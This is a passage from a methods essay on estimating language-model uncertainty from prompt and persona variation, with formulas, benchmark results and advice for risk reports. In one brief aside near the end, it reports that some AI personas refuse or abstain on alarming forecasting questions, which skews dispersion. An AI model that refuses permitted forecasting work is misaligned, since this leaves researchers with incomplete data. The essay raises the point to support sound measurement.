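Some researchers deliberately reword prompts to find out how far to trust a language model. *SPUQ* (2024), an early example, uses the original prompt and $k$ altered versions, which may paraphrase the question, change the system message (the general instructions that precede a question) or change the temperature. The model answers each version once, and the method combines the answers into a confidence score. *Inv-Entropy* (2025) similarly uses each original question and nine paraphrases of it.

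Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, isolate the effect of wording by keeping the model fixed and having it always choose its most likely answer. They collect answers to five paraphrases, group those with the same meaning, and calculate the entropy

$$U=-\sum_c \hat p(c)\ln\hat p(c),$$

where $\hat p(c)$ is the share of group $c$. Five matching answers give 0. If the answers count equally and split three to two, $U$ is 0.67.

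On factual questions from TriviaQA, this measure predicted the errors of Google's Gemma 3 27B fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.761. On school mathematics problems from GSM8K, the AUROC was 0.334, which is worse than guessing, because wrong answers tended to be more stable than right ones. Taparia and colleagues counted an answer as correct if enough of its words matched the reference answer, which is a poor way to mark mathematics, so the GSM8K result needs to be repeated with exact marking.

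Rewording may reveal little that repetition doesn't. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, compared several methods on six benchmarks, averaging over 16 models. Consistency across paraphrases predicted correct answers slightly less well than consistency across plain repeats on all six. Their own method did better than both. It puts an on-topic but uninformative sentence before the question, such as a remark that artists can release records in any year of their career. It then compares the answers with and without such sentences:

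$$C=1-\tilde D\big(P(Y\mid x),\,P^{\mathcal E}(Y\mid x)\big),$$

where $P(Y\mid x)$ is the distribution of answers to the original question, $P^{\mathcal E}(Y\mid x)$ is the distribution with the added sentences, and $\tilde D$ is the distance between the two on a scale from 0 to 1. On arithmetic word problems the AUROC was 0.917, compared with 0.861 for repeats and 0.841 for paraphrases. On high-school statistics it was only 0.597, so the method's value varies a great deal with the subject. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, likewise found no consistent winner among 24 methods that need only a model's answers.

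*When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026), a study of code generation, has a design that risk researchers could borrow. It measures the model's uncertainty about its words under several equivalent system messages and calculates the mean $H$ and variance $V$ of those measurements. It then fits the probability of failure to past results:

$$P_{\text{fail}}=\sigma(w_1H+w_2V+b),$$

where $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability. The weight $w_2$ shows whether disagreement between prompts adds anything to the average. A persona panel could enter such a formula in the same way, but only for questions with outcomes to fit it to.

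### Is prompt sensitivity itself a sign of uncertainty?

These methods rest on a reasonable argument. A model with strong evidence for an estimate should give the same estimate however the question is worded, while the estimate of a model with weak evidence should change easily with the wording. On this view, prompt sensitivity would be a form of uncertainty, and separating the two would be a mistake.

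A simple version treats a cue in the prompt as weak evidence. Suppose the model's uncertainty about a quantity has standard deviation $\tau$, and the cue suggests a value 10 points above the model's estimate, with a standard deviation $s$ of 10. As with the human forecasters who combined public and private information, the estimate moves toward the cue's value by a fraction $\tau^2/(\tau^2+s^2)$ of the gap. With $\tau=2$ it moves 0.4 points, and with $\tau=10$ it moves 5. If cues work this way, the model is less certain of the estimates that move more in response to the same cue.

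Taparia and colleagues' results on factual questions support this. The model failed on 17% of the questions where its answers were stable under both rewording and random sampling, and on 83% of those where its answers were unstable under both.

The argument fails when the model is confidently wrong. For example, Gemma 3 27B consistently named *The Gangster* as the actor Walter Matthau's first film, when the correct answer was *The Kentuckian*. Forecasts based on an outdated trend in AI progress can be just as stable, so stability doesn't rule out an error that the forecasts share.

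The simple model above also fails when the prompt changes the answer for reasons unrelated to evidence. A persona told to be conservative should answer differently even if the LLM has excellent information. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) notes that minor changes in formatting or spelling also affect answers even though the meaning stays the same, and that the mechanism is poorly understood. The simple model works only if the LLM treats every cue as evidence of the same strength.

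An ambiguous question is a third exception, since different wordings may suggest different quantities. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov et al., 2026) separates this case from the others. It generates several clarified versions of a question and splits the uncertainty of the answer into three parts: how much the answer changes with the clarification, how much it depends on which model answers, and how much randomness remains once the question is clear. The clarification part distinguished questions with necessary details removed from intact ones with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.79, while the model part did hardly better than guessing, at 0.52 to 0.53. A method like this might have flagged the ransom question that most personas misread.

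Most of the evidence for the argument also comes from questions with one correct answer, so the argument may not hold for probability estimates.

### What a risk report should publish

A risk report should give each source of dispersion separately, for every estimate that matters to its conclusions. Here is an entry for the invented example above, with further invented figures for the second base model, the ranges and their coverage:

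| Chance that the attack succeeds | |
|---|---|
| Average, base model 1 | 30% |
| Average, base model 2 | 42% |
| Standard deviation from repeated runs | 2.8 points |
| Standard deviation from wording | 4.8 points |
| Standard deviation from persona | 1.4 points |
| First-round persona averages, base model 1 | 28%, 30%, 32% |
| Average stated range | 18% to 45% |
| Past coverage of such ranges | 61% of 80 benchmark questions |

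For small probabilities, the report should also give the dispersion in log-odds. It should list the first-round answers, given before any feedback, so that readers can calculate other measures.

Stated ranges should be reported with how often similar ranges contained the true value and how many questions were checked. Coverage of 61% on 80 questions has a standard error of about 5 points, and on 10 questions it would be about 15. Researchers can also set ranges from past errors, a technique called conformal prediction. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes a version for multiple-choice questions. On three benchmarks, its answer sets contained the correct answer 90% to 91% of the time, against a target of 90%, whether or not the questions had been reworded. Such a method is reliable only for new questions that resemble the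 old ones.

Other researchers need enough detail to repeat the exercise. Kishore recommends recording model versions and access dates and keeping the raw answers, because companies update their models without notice. Researchers should also record missing answers, because if one persona refuses alarming questions more often than the others, the dispersion on those questions will shrink. Schoenegger and colleagues' four models failed to give 419 of 15,200 forecasts, and 38% of the refusals came from a single prompt that allowed the model to abstain.

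When a report estimates a latent quantity, it should name the questions used to calculate the coverage figure and explain why the author considers them similar enough to the one being estimated. Readers can then judge whether a track record of forecasting benchmark scores is good evidence of reliability in forecasts about ransomware.
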